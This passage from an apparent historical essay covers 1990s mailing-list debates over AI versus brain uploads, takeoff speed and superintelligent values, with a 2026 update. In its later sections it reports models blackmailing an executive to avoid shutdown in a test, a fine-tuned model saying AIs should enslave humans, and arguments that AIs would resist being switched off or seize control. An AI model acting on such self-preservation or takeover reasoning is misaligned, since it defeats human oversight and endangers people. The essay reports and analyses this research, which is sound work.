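After four years, the speed would in theory be infinite. Hanson replied that adding more thinkers had not had this effect in the past. The world's population had tripled since 1930, but computer speeds had not begun to double three times as often. He also didn't expect twice as many hardware researchers to halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant to illustrate positive feedback, not to make a realistic forecast.

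A small change to the sum includes Hanson's point about difficulty. If each doubling takes h times as much work as the last, the series becomes:

2 × (1 + h/2 + (h/2)² + …) years

- If h is less than 2, the total is 2 ÷ (1 − h/2) years, so there is still a runaway.
- If h is exactly 2, every doubling takes two years.
- If h is more than 2, progress slows down.

Hanson asked in 1998 whether anyone had figures for the number of researchers. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues later published some in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), calculating that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Over about twenty doublings, each was therefore roughly 15% harder than the last, so h is about 1.15. Hanson was right that the work had become harder, but in this model the added difficulty would only delay the runaway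 from 4 years to 4.7.

The model leaves out everything that faster thinking would not speed up, such as building factories, making test chips and waiting for results. Damien Sullivan, another participant, pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, but he saw no reason for this feedback to become explosive.

None of this changed Yudkowsky's mind. In September 1998 he claimed that with a computer as powerful as a brain and a team on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could build an AI with superhuman scientific ability within five years. He expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. In August 1999 he again told den Otter to expect "a sharp snap from prehuman to posthuman intelligence", and hoped that no stage in between would last long enough to be a problem.

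### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they then shared. The sequels listed in LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* include a live debate in June 2011 and a 2014 post by Hanson. "Foom" was their word for a sudden, runaway increase in intelligence.

By this time both men expected very fast growth, but they disagreed about whether a takeoff would be local, meaning that one project could leave everyone else behind. Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom*, first published on 22 November 2008, described the takeoff he considered most likely, an economy of uploads.

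In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's position as the claim that a cheap machine in someone's basement, not very capable at first, might learn to change its own mental architecture and become powerful enough to take over the world in about a weekend. Hanson thought it fair to compare this with earlier jumps in the growth of the world economy, which had involved many people who traded with one another and copied each other's methods. He expected AI developers to trade and copy too, so that no project could get far ahead using only its own discoveries.

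In his essays in the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor. While the reactor was too small, every chain reaction died out. Once Fermi's team had added enough uranium, each reaction led on average to slightly more than one other, and the process could sustain itself. As in the series from 1998, a small change in how much each improvement led to the next could determine whether an AI stalled or took off.

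A reactor illustrates a threshold well, but physicists could measure how many new reactions each reaction caused, and nobody had a similar figure for AI. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) accepted that the argument needed one. He proposed that each side write down how much further improvement it expected from a given investment in intelligence, so that people could check the claims against evidence from chess programs, chip making and human evolution.

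### AI research in 2026

Designed AI now has the first two kinds of speed. Language models write text and computer programs much faster than people do, and companies run many copies at once. The third has begun in a limited form, with companies using their models to help build the next ones.

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1% in February. The figure is only a rough guide, because people still supervised the work and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities.

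A small independent test found that AI agents were much better at engineering than at research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

If AI were already greatly speeding up its own development, new models should be improving faster and faster. The best score on Epoch AI's index of ability, which combines many tests, began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024, before AI systems were leading much research. It has since climbed by about 15 points a year, and it kept to about that pace from August 2025 to September 2026.

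AI progress so far looks more like Hanson's picture of many improvements spread across competing companies than Yudkowsky's snap. Systems that are superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others have existed for several years, whereas Yudkowsky had hoped that the stages in between would be brief. But he was right to count neural networks among the big wins, since almost all leading systems now depend on them. Finney's suggestion of a threshold also looks reasonable, because computers became faster for decades before they could take over any of the research.

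The evidence is still weak on what would happen if AI did nearly all the work. Suppose Anthropic's figure meant that AI did 26% of the research instantly, while people did the other 74% at their old speed. Research would then go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). By the same calculation, it would go ten times as fast if AI did 90% of the work, and a hundred times as fast if AI did 99%.

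## Whose values would the first superhuman minds have?

If the first superhuman minds improved as fast as Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected, people might never get a chance to correct them, so what those minds wanted at the start mattered a great deal. Uploads look like the safer choice because an upload begins as a copy of a person who already cares about other people and knows what they mean by "fair" or "harm". A designed AI has only the goals its programmers manage to give it, and they may leave out something important.

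Neither den Otter nor Yudkowsky accepted this comparison. Den Otter wanted to become an upload, but he didn't expect human kindness to survive in anyone who became superintelligent. Yudkowsky agreed that most human feelings would disappear, and said he would trust a well-written AI over any human, including himself.

### Den Otter's case for going first

Den Otter had settled on his plan by September 1998. He thought that only a handful of people understood how large the coming changes were, and that almost all of these people were transhumanists, who want to use technology to improve the human body and mind. He wanted them to get rich, build a research facility, and turn human beings into superintelligences by gradually uploading and enhancing them, rather than starting from AIs.

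In July 1999 he called Yudkowsky's preference for AI "reckless to the point of being suicidal". He proposed uploading everyone in the project at the same moment, so that nobody could get ahead. A member writing as paul@i2.to (1999), in *IA vs. AI was*, answered "Exactly!" and said he had been promoting IA all along.

Den Otter's plan rested on a theory about what happens to motives as intelligence increases:

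1. Evolution gave people altruism, friendship and honour because people are weak and mortal and need each other's help.
2. A superintelligence would need nobody's help and could rewrite its own motives, so it would get rid of these feelings if it ever had them.
3. It would still want to exist, and any other powerful mind might threaten it or compete for resources.
4. It would therefore try to bring everything under its control, and would remove human beings because they might create a competitor.

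Den Otter knew that this applies to uploads as much as to AIs. He didn't expect the first uploads to look after everyone else, so he wrote that anyone serious about survival "must be in the first wave". He thought that if several people became superintelligent together, none would be strong enough to crush the rest, and they would probably compromise.

Max More doubted that superintelligences would see other minds as a threat. He argued that more uploads would mean more people to trade with, and that even extremely powerful beings should benefit from cooperation. Den Otter replied that beyond a certain level of power, the harm from competition outweighs the benefits, and that a mind that could build itself another computing module whenever it got stuck would not need partners.

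More was right that two people can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. But the stronger one may gain still more by taking what the weaker one owns. People trade with their neighbours partly because robbing them is risky, and a superintelligence might not face that risk.

In November 1999 the science-fiction writer Charlie Stross asked why an upload would harm anybody when there would be more than enough matter to turn into computers. Converting the whole solar system would take a long time, so he expected many years to pass before uploads and ordinary people competed for resources. This is a good answer to the fear of scarcity, but den Otter worried more that a superintelligence would want to eliminate possible rivals while they were still weak.

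His plan also had a practical weakness. In March 1999 Yudkowsky pointed out that uploading would probably take a huge organisation, which would be unlikely to choose a man whose philosophy seemed to be "The hell with any poor fools who get in my way". He thought it would pick someone known for respecting other people's goals, such as Lee Daniel Crocker, another member of the list. He concluded that altruism was the best strategy even from a selfish perspective.

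### Yudkowsky's case for altruism

Yudkowsky accepted much of den Otter's theory, including that people would be like bugs to "Powers", the list's word for superintelligences, and that Powers would have no use for love or honour. But he could not see why den Otter made an exception for selfishness, which evolution had also produced.

"Altruism is the default state of intelligence," Yudkowsky wrote on 28 July 1999, whereas selfishness "takes *work*". By altruism he meant trying to make the correct choice, without any warm feelings towards others. A selfish mind needs an extra rule that it matters more than everything else in the world. A mind without that rule is simpler, so he thought programmers would get one unless they added selfishness on purpose.

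The argument is a reason to doubt that every intelligent mind must be selfish, but a mind that gives itself no special importance may not give people any either. A program whose only goal is to calculate more digits of pi is not selfish in Yudkowsky's sense, yet it has no reason to leave anyone alive if it could use their atoms to build processors. Den Otter complained that Yudkowsky was describing common sense, not altruism, and told him to find another word.

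Yudkowsky reasoned that if an objective morality exists, a superintelligence will discover it and act accordingly. His argument began from the premise that nobody knows what that morality is. Bostrom had challenged this premise in December 1998, replying that everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. They might also know, he added, that it would be good for people now alive to survive the Singularity. In that case, they should not pursue a Singularity without caring who survived it.

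Yudkowsky said only that there was at least a 90% probability that such torture was not right. He argued that superintelligences would recognise human survival as a moral duty without help if it really was one, and that people had no business insisting on it otherwise. He conceded that "we have a REAL problem" if superintelligences were not bound by morality, but saw no way to find out except by trying.

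Bostrom also pointed out that "moral" and "good" are words in a human language, so it would not be surprising if their meaning depended partly on human concerns. Yudkowsky answered that someone could have defended a flat Earth the same way 500 years earlier. Yudkowsky's comparison assumes that morality, like the shape of a planet, is a fact any observer could discover, which Bostrom had questioned.

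In September 1998, Yudkowsky wrote that he was still sure the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from "taking us apart for spare atoms".

### One per cent against ten

On 25 July 1999 Yudkowsky tried to persuade den Otter by comparing two probabilities. He put den Otter's chance of being among the first six people to upload at 1%, which he considered extremely optimistic, and the chance that AIs would be benevolent at 10%, which he considered extremely pessimistic. "Therefore it's 10 times better to concentrate on AI," he concluded.

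The 1% figure was generous. Yudkowsky also gave a figure of one in a billion, the chance that someone chosen at random from the world's six billion people would be among the first six.

But the two numbers measure different things. The 1% is the chance that one particular man gets into the first group, while the 10% is the chance that an AI treats everybody well. Even someone who cared only about his own survival would need a third number, the chance that the first uploads would be kind to the people they had left behind. Suppose that:

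- p is the chance that an AI would be benevolent
- f is the chance of being in the first group of uploads, and everyone in that group survives
- q is the chance that the first uploads would treat everyone else well

Then, if either technology arrives in time:

chance of surviving with AI = p

chance of surviving with uploads = f + (1 − f) × q

If f is 1% and both p and q are 10%, the chance with uploads is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10 = 10.9%, slightly better than with AI. Yudkowsky's tenfold advantage appears only if q is zero, and he did not believe q was zero. He had told den Otter that if the first uploads were charitable, it would be much safer to be in the second wave. In March, he had even argued that anyone whose self survived the change would not kill other people.

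Den Otter believed that q was close to zero, but he thought the same of p. If every superintelligence is selfish, a 1% chance of being one of them is better than no chance.

For humanity as a whole, f hardly matters, because the first group would be a very small part of the population. The comparison then depends on whether AIs or uploads are more likely to be kind, and on which can arrive before a war. Yudkowsky relied heavily on timing, since he expected AI to arrive twenty years before uploading.

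Den Otter asked why the first group should have only six members when it could have 6,000. If half of all serious transhumanists joined, he thought each member would have a better chance than 1%, because almost nobody else had the vision to compete. He also asked whether Yudkowsky would get into a machine that killed him 90% of the time and gave him total bliss the other 10%. Yudkowsky said he would look for better odds too, but den Otter had not offered any.

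By den Otter's own estimate, uploading many people together would give everyone a better than 10% chance of surviving, and the uploads themselves up to 50%. If the uploads kept their personalities, he reasoned, the altruists among them would protect ordinary humans, and the others probably wouldn't risk a war over it. If their personalities changed beyond recognition, humanity would be no worse off than with an AI. Yudkowsky thought such a change much more likely, which would leave uploading with no advantage to make up for the longer wait.

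| Forecaster | What the figure measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, July 1999 | Den Otter is among the first six uploads | 1%, as an optimistic limit |
| Yudkowsky, July 1999 | AIs are benevolent | 10%, as a pessimistic limit |
| Yudkowsky, July 1999 | Superintelligences are benevolent | 50% |
| Den Otter, July 1999 | Everyone survives if a large group uploads | Over 10% |
| Den Otter, July 1999 | Members of that group survive | Up to 50% |
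| Den Otter, January 2000 | Superintelligences kill us | Much greater than 50% |
| Yudkowsky, March 2000 | AI succeeds | 10–70% |
| Yudkowsky, March 2000 | One member of an upload group succeeds | At most 0.1% |
| Den Otter, March 2000 | An upload survives | 10–70% |

Yudkowsky said 50% because he saw so many conflicting arguments about superintelligences that "you might as well flip a coin". For instance, if superintelligences always expanded, an older civilisation's machines should have consumed the Earth already, but if they liked to help, they should have sent robots. He wrote on 1 August that his estimate was 10% on some days and 70% on others. Even at 10%, he thought AI was humanity's best chance, though he added that it was not his job to care whether humanity survived.

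In March 2000 the two men were still comparing odds. Yudkowsky now wanted the first AI to act as a "Sysop", a single superintelligence that would enforce rules for everyone, much as an operating system controls the programs on a computer. He had put its chance of success at 30%, a number he admitted he had "pulled out of thin air". He gave each member of a group of a thousand uploads at most a 0.1% chance, because he expected the first one to pull ahead to become the only Power.

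He also estimated the prizes. A person living under the Sysop might get 10⁴⁷ particles to compute with, and a sole surviving upload 10⁵⁶. Multiplying the prizes by the chances gives a surprising result:

- The Sysop is worth between 10⁴⁶ and 7 × 10⁴⁶ particles.
- Uploading, at his range of one in a billion to 0.1%, is worth between 10⁴⁷ and 10⁵³.

Someone who only wanted as many particles as possible should therefore have chosen uploading, even at the worst odds. Yudkowsky and den Otter agreed that survival mattered more than the number of particles.

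### Is survival a goal or a means?

Den Otter thought he could show that a rational mind must be selfish. "Survival is the basic prerequisite for everything else," he wrote on 1 August 1999. He called it an auxiliary goal, "but one that must always be included".

Yudkowsky focused on the word "auxiliary". He distinguished between supergoals, which a mind wants for their own sake, and subgoals, which it wants because they help achieve something else. If someone's supergoal is to maximize total human pleasure, it may make sense to die for it. Survival is therefore a subgoal of most goals but not all, and it doesn't determine what a mind should do once it has survived. He accused den Otter of moving from "useful for most goals" to "useful for all goals", and from there to "the only goal worth having".

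He applied this to himself. He wouldn't mind if AIs that shared his goal exterminated him because they no longer needed him to reach it, since his survival would then have lost its value. He wanted power to go to any mind with his goals, whether or not it was his own.

In the message Yudkowsky was answering, den Otter had written that pleasure is better than death. He thought that seeking the greatest possible pleasure was the most sensible of the arbitrary goals a mind could have, and that survival, knowledge and influence would follow from it. This gives den Otter a supergoal, but not one that every superintelligence must share. Yudkowsky also objected that pleasure is how the brain signals that it has achieved something. He compared pursuing pleasure for its own sake to an AI raising the number on its happiness indicator and concluding that it is happy.

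Den Otter made a better argument in March 2000. A system without goals would do nothing, he wrote, so a superintelligence must have some. He argued that it must survive to achieve them, and must control its surroundings to be sure of surviving. It does not fully control other intelligent beings, so it will study them and rank them as threats or benefits. He expected self-preservation to appear "spontaneously" in any truly intelligent system with motivation, even if nobody had programmed it in.

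AI theorists later developed the same idea. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that machines with very different goals would still resist being switched off and try to acquire resources. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and combined it with the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

If they are right, den Otter had identified a real danger but was wrong to call it selfishness. A mind can fight for its existence because it wants to cure diseases and nobody else will. Yudkowsky's distinction also implies that such a mind would sometimes stop fighting, for example if its successor had the same goals and was better at achieving them. A mind whose final goals included human welfare would have a reason to protect people even when it no longer needed them. In 1999 neither man had explained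 how to give a mind such a goal.

### Could human values survive a redesign?

Yudkowsky's other reason for preferring AI was that the human mind did not evolve to be modified. Evolution produced brains that work well enough in one kind of body, with no provision for adding parts. An upload that wanted to become superintelligent would have to change nearly everything about its mind.

In *&gt;H: Upgrading*, Yudkowsky (1999) described how he would upgrade a brain. He expected its basic methods to be almost impossible to understand from the inside, like trying to grasp the spirit of a painting one pixel at a time. He would therefore study the connections between its larger parts, hoping to add new parts or replace old ones. He would make backups and operate on a duplicate.

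An upload that alters its own mind has to judge the result with the altered mind. Yudkowsky gave the example of anosognosia, in which a patient with damage to the right side of the brain may not know that their left arm is paralysed. The patients make excuses for not moving the arm and become angry if anyone contradicts them. An upload that had damaged its own conscience might be just as sure that nothing was wrong.

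He preferred an AI with a clean design and readable source code, because a programmer could check its motives and it would be built to tolerate changes. He said he would trust Elisson, the AI in his design document *Coding a Transhuman AI*, more than himself. He wrote that den Otter trusted his own mind only because den Otter didn't know how it worked.

Den Otter replied that the AI would begin as a flawed human creation, so he saw no reason to trust it more than the people who programmed it. He later added that a programmer as clever as Yudkowsky could hide almost anything in the source code. In March 2000 he admitted that people couldn't be trusted either. If somebody had to build a superintelligent AI, he wanted three to ten AIs to vote on every decision, like the computers in an airliner. Yudkowsky thought that AIs with the same design would have the same faults.

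In September 1999, Yudkowsky argued that if an uploaded den Otter became a Power and kept any of his original motives, selfish or not, engineers could use "the same pattern" to make a reliably benevolent AI. If none of his motives survived, Yudkowsky argued, the Power would not be den Otter in any sense he cared about, and he would gain nothing by going first.

This shows that uploads and AIs face the same problem of keeping their goals as they change. But a brain might preserve its owner's values by some mechanism that nobody can describe. An upload would include that mechanism anyway, while an AI programmer would have to discover it.

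The two men found a possible compromise. Yudkowsky offered to run the uploading machinery for den Otter's group, or to write an AI that would do it. Den Otter said in December 1999 that he would gladly help with a specialised AI for uploading people, since Yudkowsky would get his Singularity and the others would get "their shot at godhood".

### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

By March 2000 Yudkowsky no longer described altruism as the default. He wrote that it was "at the core, inertia" unless objective morality confirmed it. If so, a mind is altruistic mainly because it started out that way, and somebody has to make sure that it starts out altruistic.

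He later published several accounts of how he had gone wrong. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, which he posted in September 2008, he reconstructed the argument he had used since 1997. Let m be the chance that life has a meaning, and V the value of building a superintelligence if it does. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero. The expected value is:

m × V + (1 − m) × 0 = m × V

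The second term disappears, so he thought he could always act as if life had a meaning. Since people had failed to discover that meaning, he thought they should build a superintelligence to find it. If someone objected that it might kill everybody, he could answer that either this was right or nothing was, in which case there was no reason not to build it.

He now saw many faults in this. The most important was that he had assumed, without noticing, that an argument able to compel any mind would be the same thing as what people mean by "right". Bostrom had raised almost the same objection in 1998. Even if no argument could compel every possible mind to spare human lives, people would still have good reason to object to being killed.

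Yudkowsky warned readers that he did not trust his memory of these old ideas and could not bear to reread his own writing, but his account fits what he wrote to Bostrom at the time.

Yudkowsky's doubt began in 2000 with what he thought was a small problem. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was paying for the new Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. Yudkowsky did not want to take Atkins's money for a project that might ignore his wish to stay alive, so he started designing a fallback morality, to be used only if superintelligences did not find their own.

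For the first time, he had to ask how anyone would put a morality into a program. He could no longer leave the details to the superintelligence, and the more he worked on them, the less mysterious the subject seemed.

The result was a long technical work in 2001, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which set out the design features and mental architecture an AI would need to be benevolent and analysed how its psychology might differ from a human's. He had thus accepted that benevolence had to be designed, although he still hoped that his old argument would turn out to be right. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* dates his full realisation to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and understood what they would have done.

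In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) then proposed that a friendly AI should, roughly, work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and act where those wishes agreed. He now wanted the AI to take its goals from human beings, whereas in August 1999 he had promised to oppose anyone who advocated human survival "at all costs" or tried to program an AI with the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids robots to harm people.

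Yudkowsky later came closer to den Otter's view of the danger of AI, but for a different reason. Den Otter expected a superintelligence to destroy people because it was selfish, while Yudkowsky came to expect that most possible AIs would do so because their goals would have nothing to do with people and they could use human bodies and the Earth as raw material.

### What later writers expected of uploads

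Den Otter had pictured uploads as individuals who would each look after themselves. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute argued that competition could instead favour groups of copies so loyal that each member would accept deletion for the group's good.

Hanson had already argued that cheap copying would select for people willing to be copied. Shulman looked at what would help a whole group succeed. Its managers could save a copy of a skilled and trustworthy worker, test it in many situations, and run thousands more from the same saved state. At the end of a job, they could delete the workers, much like Hanson's spurs, and start again from that state. This would work best if the workers did not mind being deleted because they identified more with the group or its purpose than with their own survival.

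Such a group would have little trouble with theft, rivalry or leaks. Restarting the workers from a saved state would also address part of Yudkowsky's worry about redesign, since they would not exist long enough to change much.

Copies of one person could be loyal to each other without being kind to everyone else. Governments today depend on soldiers and police officers who may refuse to fire on a crowd. A ruler with an army of identical uploads would need to find only one person who would never refuse. The first superhuman minds could therefore have human values, but only those of a very small number of people.

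In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom listed the inheritance of human motives as one possible advantage of uploads, but he questioned how much it was worth. An imperfect scan or model might damage those motives, and even an accurate copy of a decent person might behave badly with enormous power in a strange environment. Like Hanson, he thought that people could adjust an upload's motives with the digital equivalent of drugs. That could help keep uploads safe, but it would give whoever controlled them a great deal of influence over the uploads' desires.

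Damage to an upload's motives could be hard to detect. Some people have normal intelligence but very little sympathy for others. Likewise, a model of a brain might pass every test of memory and reasoning even if an error in how it handled hormones had left it indifferent to suffering. Errors of this kind already occur in much simpler models, such as the simulated fly in which one neuron had the wrong chemical.

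Still, a slightly damaged copy of a kind person would probably start out closer to human values than an AI whose programmers had given no thought to values. Uploads have less of an advantage if programmers know how to give an AI good values, or if the uploads later change a lot. Leitl warned in 1999 that human nature "won't soon be a constant".

Some of the old Extropians, including More, Yudkowsky, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, were still arguing about this in an online debate in January 2026. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports the suggestion that if people cannot make powerful AI safe, they might do better to enhance their own brains, perhaps by merging with AI. Yudkowsky remained sceptical.

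### Minds trained on human writing

Language models fit neither side of the 1999 argument. They are not copies of one person's brain, and nobody writes their goals into source code. They learn from human writing, which contains both kindness and cruelty, so developers also train them to behave in particular ways.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a long document it calls a constitution, which describes the character it wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic wants them to be honest, care for others and accept human oversight, and it generally favours good judgement over fixed rules. A developer can write such a document in ordinary language because the model has already learned what the words mean from how people use them. In 1999 this would have seemed an enormous shortcut, but training a model on a description of good character does not guarantee that it will have one.

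The evidence from ordinary use looks fairly reassuring. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang and colleagues at Anthropic used software to examine about 300,000 conversations in which Claude had to make a judgement. Claude most often expressed practical values such as helpfulness, professionalism and clarity. Values such as dominance and amorality were rare, and seemed to appear mostly when users had tricked the model into ignoring its training. Anthropic was studying its own product, and the study measured what Claude wrote in conversation rather than what it would do with more power.

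Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), looked for less obvious preferences by asking models to choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes. The larger models chose more consistently, as if they were following a ranking of the outcomes. Some of the rankings were disturbing. One model valued lives very differently depending on the person's country, which its developers had certainly not intended. However, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that models' answers to questions about values can change with the format of the questions. Forced choices may therefore make a model's preferences look more settled than they are.

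Even good behaviour can be fragile. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. None of the examples mentioned ethics or world domination. Afterwards, on selected questions unrelated to programming, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, and sometimes wrote that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the training examples had the user ask for the same flawed code for a computer security class. They first reported this in 2025, and *Nature* published a version in January 2026.

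The result resembles what Yudkowsky feared would happen if someone altered a human mind, because a small change in one area had large, unintended effects elsewhere. He had expected clean design to prevent this in AIs. But engineers do not design a trained network's internal structure part by part, so in this respect it is closer to a brain than to Elisson.

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, also provides some evidence on den Otter's claim about self-preservation. They gave 16 models from several companies control of an invented business's email account. Each model learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Many threatened to expose him. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of trials, and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

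The researchers had designed the situation to leave the models few other options, and they had not seen models do this in real use. Still, nobody had programmed the models to value survival, so the behaviour is roughly what den Otter predicted. In one version, the researchers told the models that their replacement would pursue the same goals. A mind that valued survival only as a means, as Yudkowsky recommended, should then have been willing to be replaced, but the models often used blackmail anyway.

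They may have been imitating people. Human writing is full of characters who will do almost anything to stay alive, and of fictional computers that refuse to be switched off.

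## Should anyone have tried to make one path come first?

People who thought one kind of superhuman mind would be safer had a reason to help it arrive first. They could put money and effort into the path they preferred, or try to delay the other. Hanson wanted to speed up uploading, and den Otter wanted to slow down AI. Yudkowsky thought holding any technology back would do more harm than good, so he wanted people to build AI as soon as they could.

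### Hanson's case against delay

Near the end of his 1994 essay, Hanson argued that if frightened voters demanded a ban on uploads, it would probably only delay them. He expected that without a world government, some other country would develop uploads anyway. Even under a world government, people might use encryption to upload and copy themselves in secret.

He thought delaying uploading would make its effects worse, because computers would keep getting cheaper while politicians held up brain scanning and modelling. Suppose a copy would cost $1 million today, and computing becomes a hundred times cheaper in a decade, as Merkle assumed. A company with $1 billion could start with 1,000 copies today, but with 100,000 after a ten-year ban. Workers would then have less time to adjust, and the first few people to upload would have an even greater advantage.

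Hanson concluded that delaying uploads would make the transition more unequal and more sudden, and that a sudden transition was more likely to cause military and social trouble. He advised technology developers to consider helping uploads arrive sooner.

In a footnote, he reached the opposite conclusion about assemblers. Ordinary factories would improve while people waited, so the assembler would be a smaller advance when it came, unless engineers had spent the wait designing things for it to build. They could then start making all of those things at once.

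This footnote also weakens Hanson's argument about uploads. If uploading is delayed, ordinary software has longer to improve, and it may do some of the work that uploads would have done. Hanson gave this possibility little weight because he assumed AI would remain hard.

Hanson was also comparing early uploads with late ones, and his argument is not a reason to want uploads before AI. Programmers who learned to design a mind after decades of falling computer prices could also run enormous numbers of copies at once. Anyone who wanted to hurry uploads for Hanson's reason alone would have to consider hurrying AI too.

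### Den Otter's plan to wait on Mars

On 25 March 1999, den Otter wrote that a rational person would delay the Singularity "at (almost?) any cost" until he could become superintelligent himself. He would rather have no Singularity than live at the mercy of "posthuman Gods", and he didn't care whether they had begun as AIs or as people.

Yudkowsky had just told den Otter that humanity could not wait, because a war fought with nanotechnology was likely before 2015. Den Otter responded that he wanted to leave Earth in a spacecraft that could keep its passengers alive for at least ten years. He suggested a basic colony on Mars, using a larger version of the engineer Robert Zubrin's Mars Direct plan. Research on uploading would continue at full speed during the journey and after the landing.

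He thought Yudkowsky worried too much about nanotechnology, which he called "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", and too little about superintelligence. People could run from, hide from or even defeat weapons, but they had much less hope against a mind far smarter than their own.

If he was right about that, Mars would not have helped. The colonists might have escaped a war, but they could not have hidden from an AI that became superintelligent on Earth. They would also have been trying to finish uploading first with a handful of people and the equipment they had brought, while AI researchers on Earth had the rest of the world's resources.

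Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, replied the same day that the delay was "not practical". The first uploads would be expensive, and the price would fall only as more people used the technology. If everyone refused to let anyone else go first, nobody would ever upload. Lorrey thought the issue was trust. He proposed interviewing candidates with lie detectors and voice analysers, then having them swear something like an oath of office, because he considered being a god an office.

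Den Otter agreed that early uploads would be expensive, but he did not expect the price to fall. He thought a few laboratories would build costly prototypes, and the Singularity would follow before uploading became an ordinary product. He trusted nobody, so he wanted a group to upload together under a contract. He thought Lorrey's interviews would catch only bad liars and openly unstable people, and that even the kindest person might turn murderous after becoming superintelligent.

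Cost, which Lorrey raised, is a serious problem for uploading as a group. If each early upload cost $1 billion, six would cost $6 billion, but the 6,000 that den Otter later suggested would cost $6 trillion. The group could wait for the price to fall, but then others could afford to upload too. Den Otter's objection to the interviews also applies to his contract. If nobody can predict how a person will behave after the change, a promise made beforehand gives very little assurance.

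### Can you steer a car by shooting out its tyres?

That summer den Otter remarked, with a winking face, that it would not be hard to stop Yudkowsky from writing an AI. Yudkowsky agreed that one bullet would do it, but said AI would then just take a few more years. Den Otter thought that delay might be enough to let uploading win.

On 28 July Yudkowsky replied that stopping AI researchers was like trying to steer a car by shooting out its tyres. He said they both cared much more about which outcome came than about whether it came in ten years or twenty. He argued that nanotechnology would keep advancing if AI were slowed down. The delay might make uploads slightly more likely to beat AI, but it would increase the risk of the planet's destruction by much more.

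Yudkowsky expected AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040, so den Otter needed somebody to hold up AI for more than twenty years and prevent a nanotechnological war for more than twenty-five. A few days later Yudkowsky narrowed the gap by accepting that uploads might follow assemblers within four years, but he still expected the weapons to come first.

He also pointed out that the same people often worked on several paths. He had written a guide to intelligence enhancement, so shooting him would damage IA more than AI.

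Hardware was another shared resource. Yudkowsky said that by the time anyone could secretly run 6,000 people on one computer, AI would be easy. On such a machine, he said, even Leitl's evolved programs, Lenat's old program EURISKO and spreadsheets would become superintelligent. He was exaggerating, but faster computers cannot help uploads without also helping AI.

His broader argument was that every extra condition makes a plan less likely to succeed. Den Otter's group had to raise the money, keep its members from uploading early, finish before anyone built an AI, move their minds without a break in consciousness, upload everybody at once, improve at the same pace, and then not fight. If each of these seven steps had an 80% chance of success, and they were independent of each other, the whole plan would have a 21% chance:

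0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21

Yudkowsky thought that any group with a list of conditions would lose to a "reckless researcher" who wanted only to make an AI work, because the researcher would have far fewer steps to complete. He thought this was true both of groups that wanted safeguards on AI and of groups that wanted to hold back nanotechnology until people could travel in space.

Den Otter answered that the easier course was not necessarily the right one. He compared Yudkowsky to a man punching holes in a sinking ship when he should have been building a life raft. Yudkowsky replied that he rather liked the part about the holes, and that he thought humanity would sink whatever anyone did, so people should punch the holes "and hope we can breathe water".

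He was right that conditions slow a project down, but some of them are needed to make the result worth having. A researcher who skips every precaution is more likely to finish an AI, but may also be more likely to be killed by it. Yudkowsky soon came to agree, and by 2001 he was drawing up a long list of requirements for a friendly AI. Like den Otter, he now had to finish before people who were less careful.

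### What was the Oxford roadmap for?

Eight years after these exchanges, Hanson, Merkle and Leitl were among the experts at a workshop on brain emulation that the Future of Humanity Institute hosted in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. The report that followed was *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008).

Sandberg and Bostrom wanted to know whether emulation was feasible and what researchers would have to do first. The workshop left out economics, ethics and personal identity, so they took no position on whether uploads ought to come before AI. They argued that even an unlikely technology is worth studying if its effects would be enormous, and that nobody could form a well-founded opinion about how close it was without studying it. Like Merkle, they thought emulation was easier to plan for than AI, because its goal was well defined, while nobody had a clear measure of how far away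 AI was.

They knew that people can claim almost anything about a machine nobody has built, so they borrowed a rule from Nick Szabo, who had commented on drafts of Hanson's 1994 essay. Szabo wanted anyone who proposed an untested technology to list the assumptions that nobody had checked in a laboratory and the experiments that could check them. He thought no one should rely on the proposal for an important decision until then. By this standard, den Otter and Yudkowsky had been planning for humanity's survival on almost no evidence.

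Sandberg and Bostrom listed several benefits that would come before a complete emulation. One was that engineers could use partial results in AI. They presented this as a reason to support the research, but by 2014 Bostrom saw it as one of the main dangers.

### Does the order of research matter?

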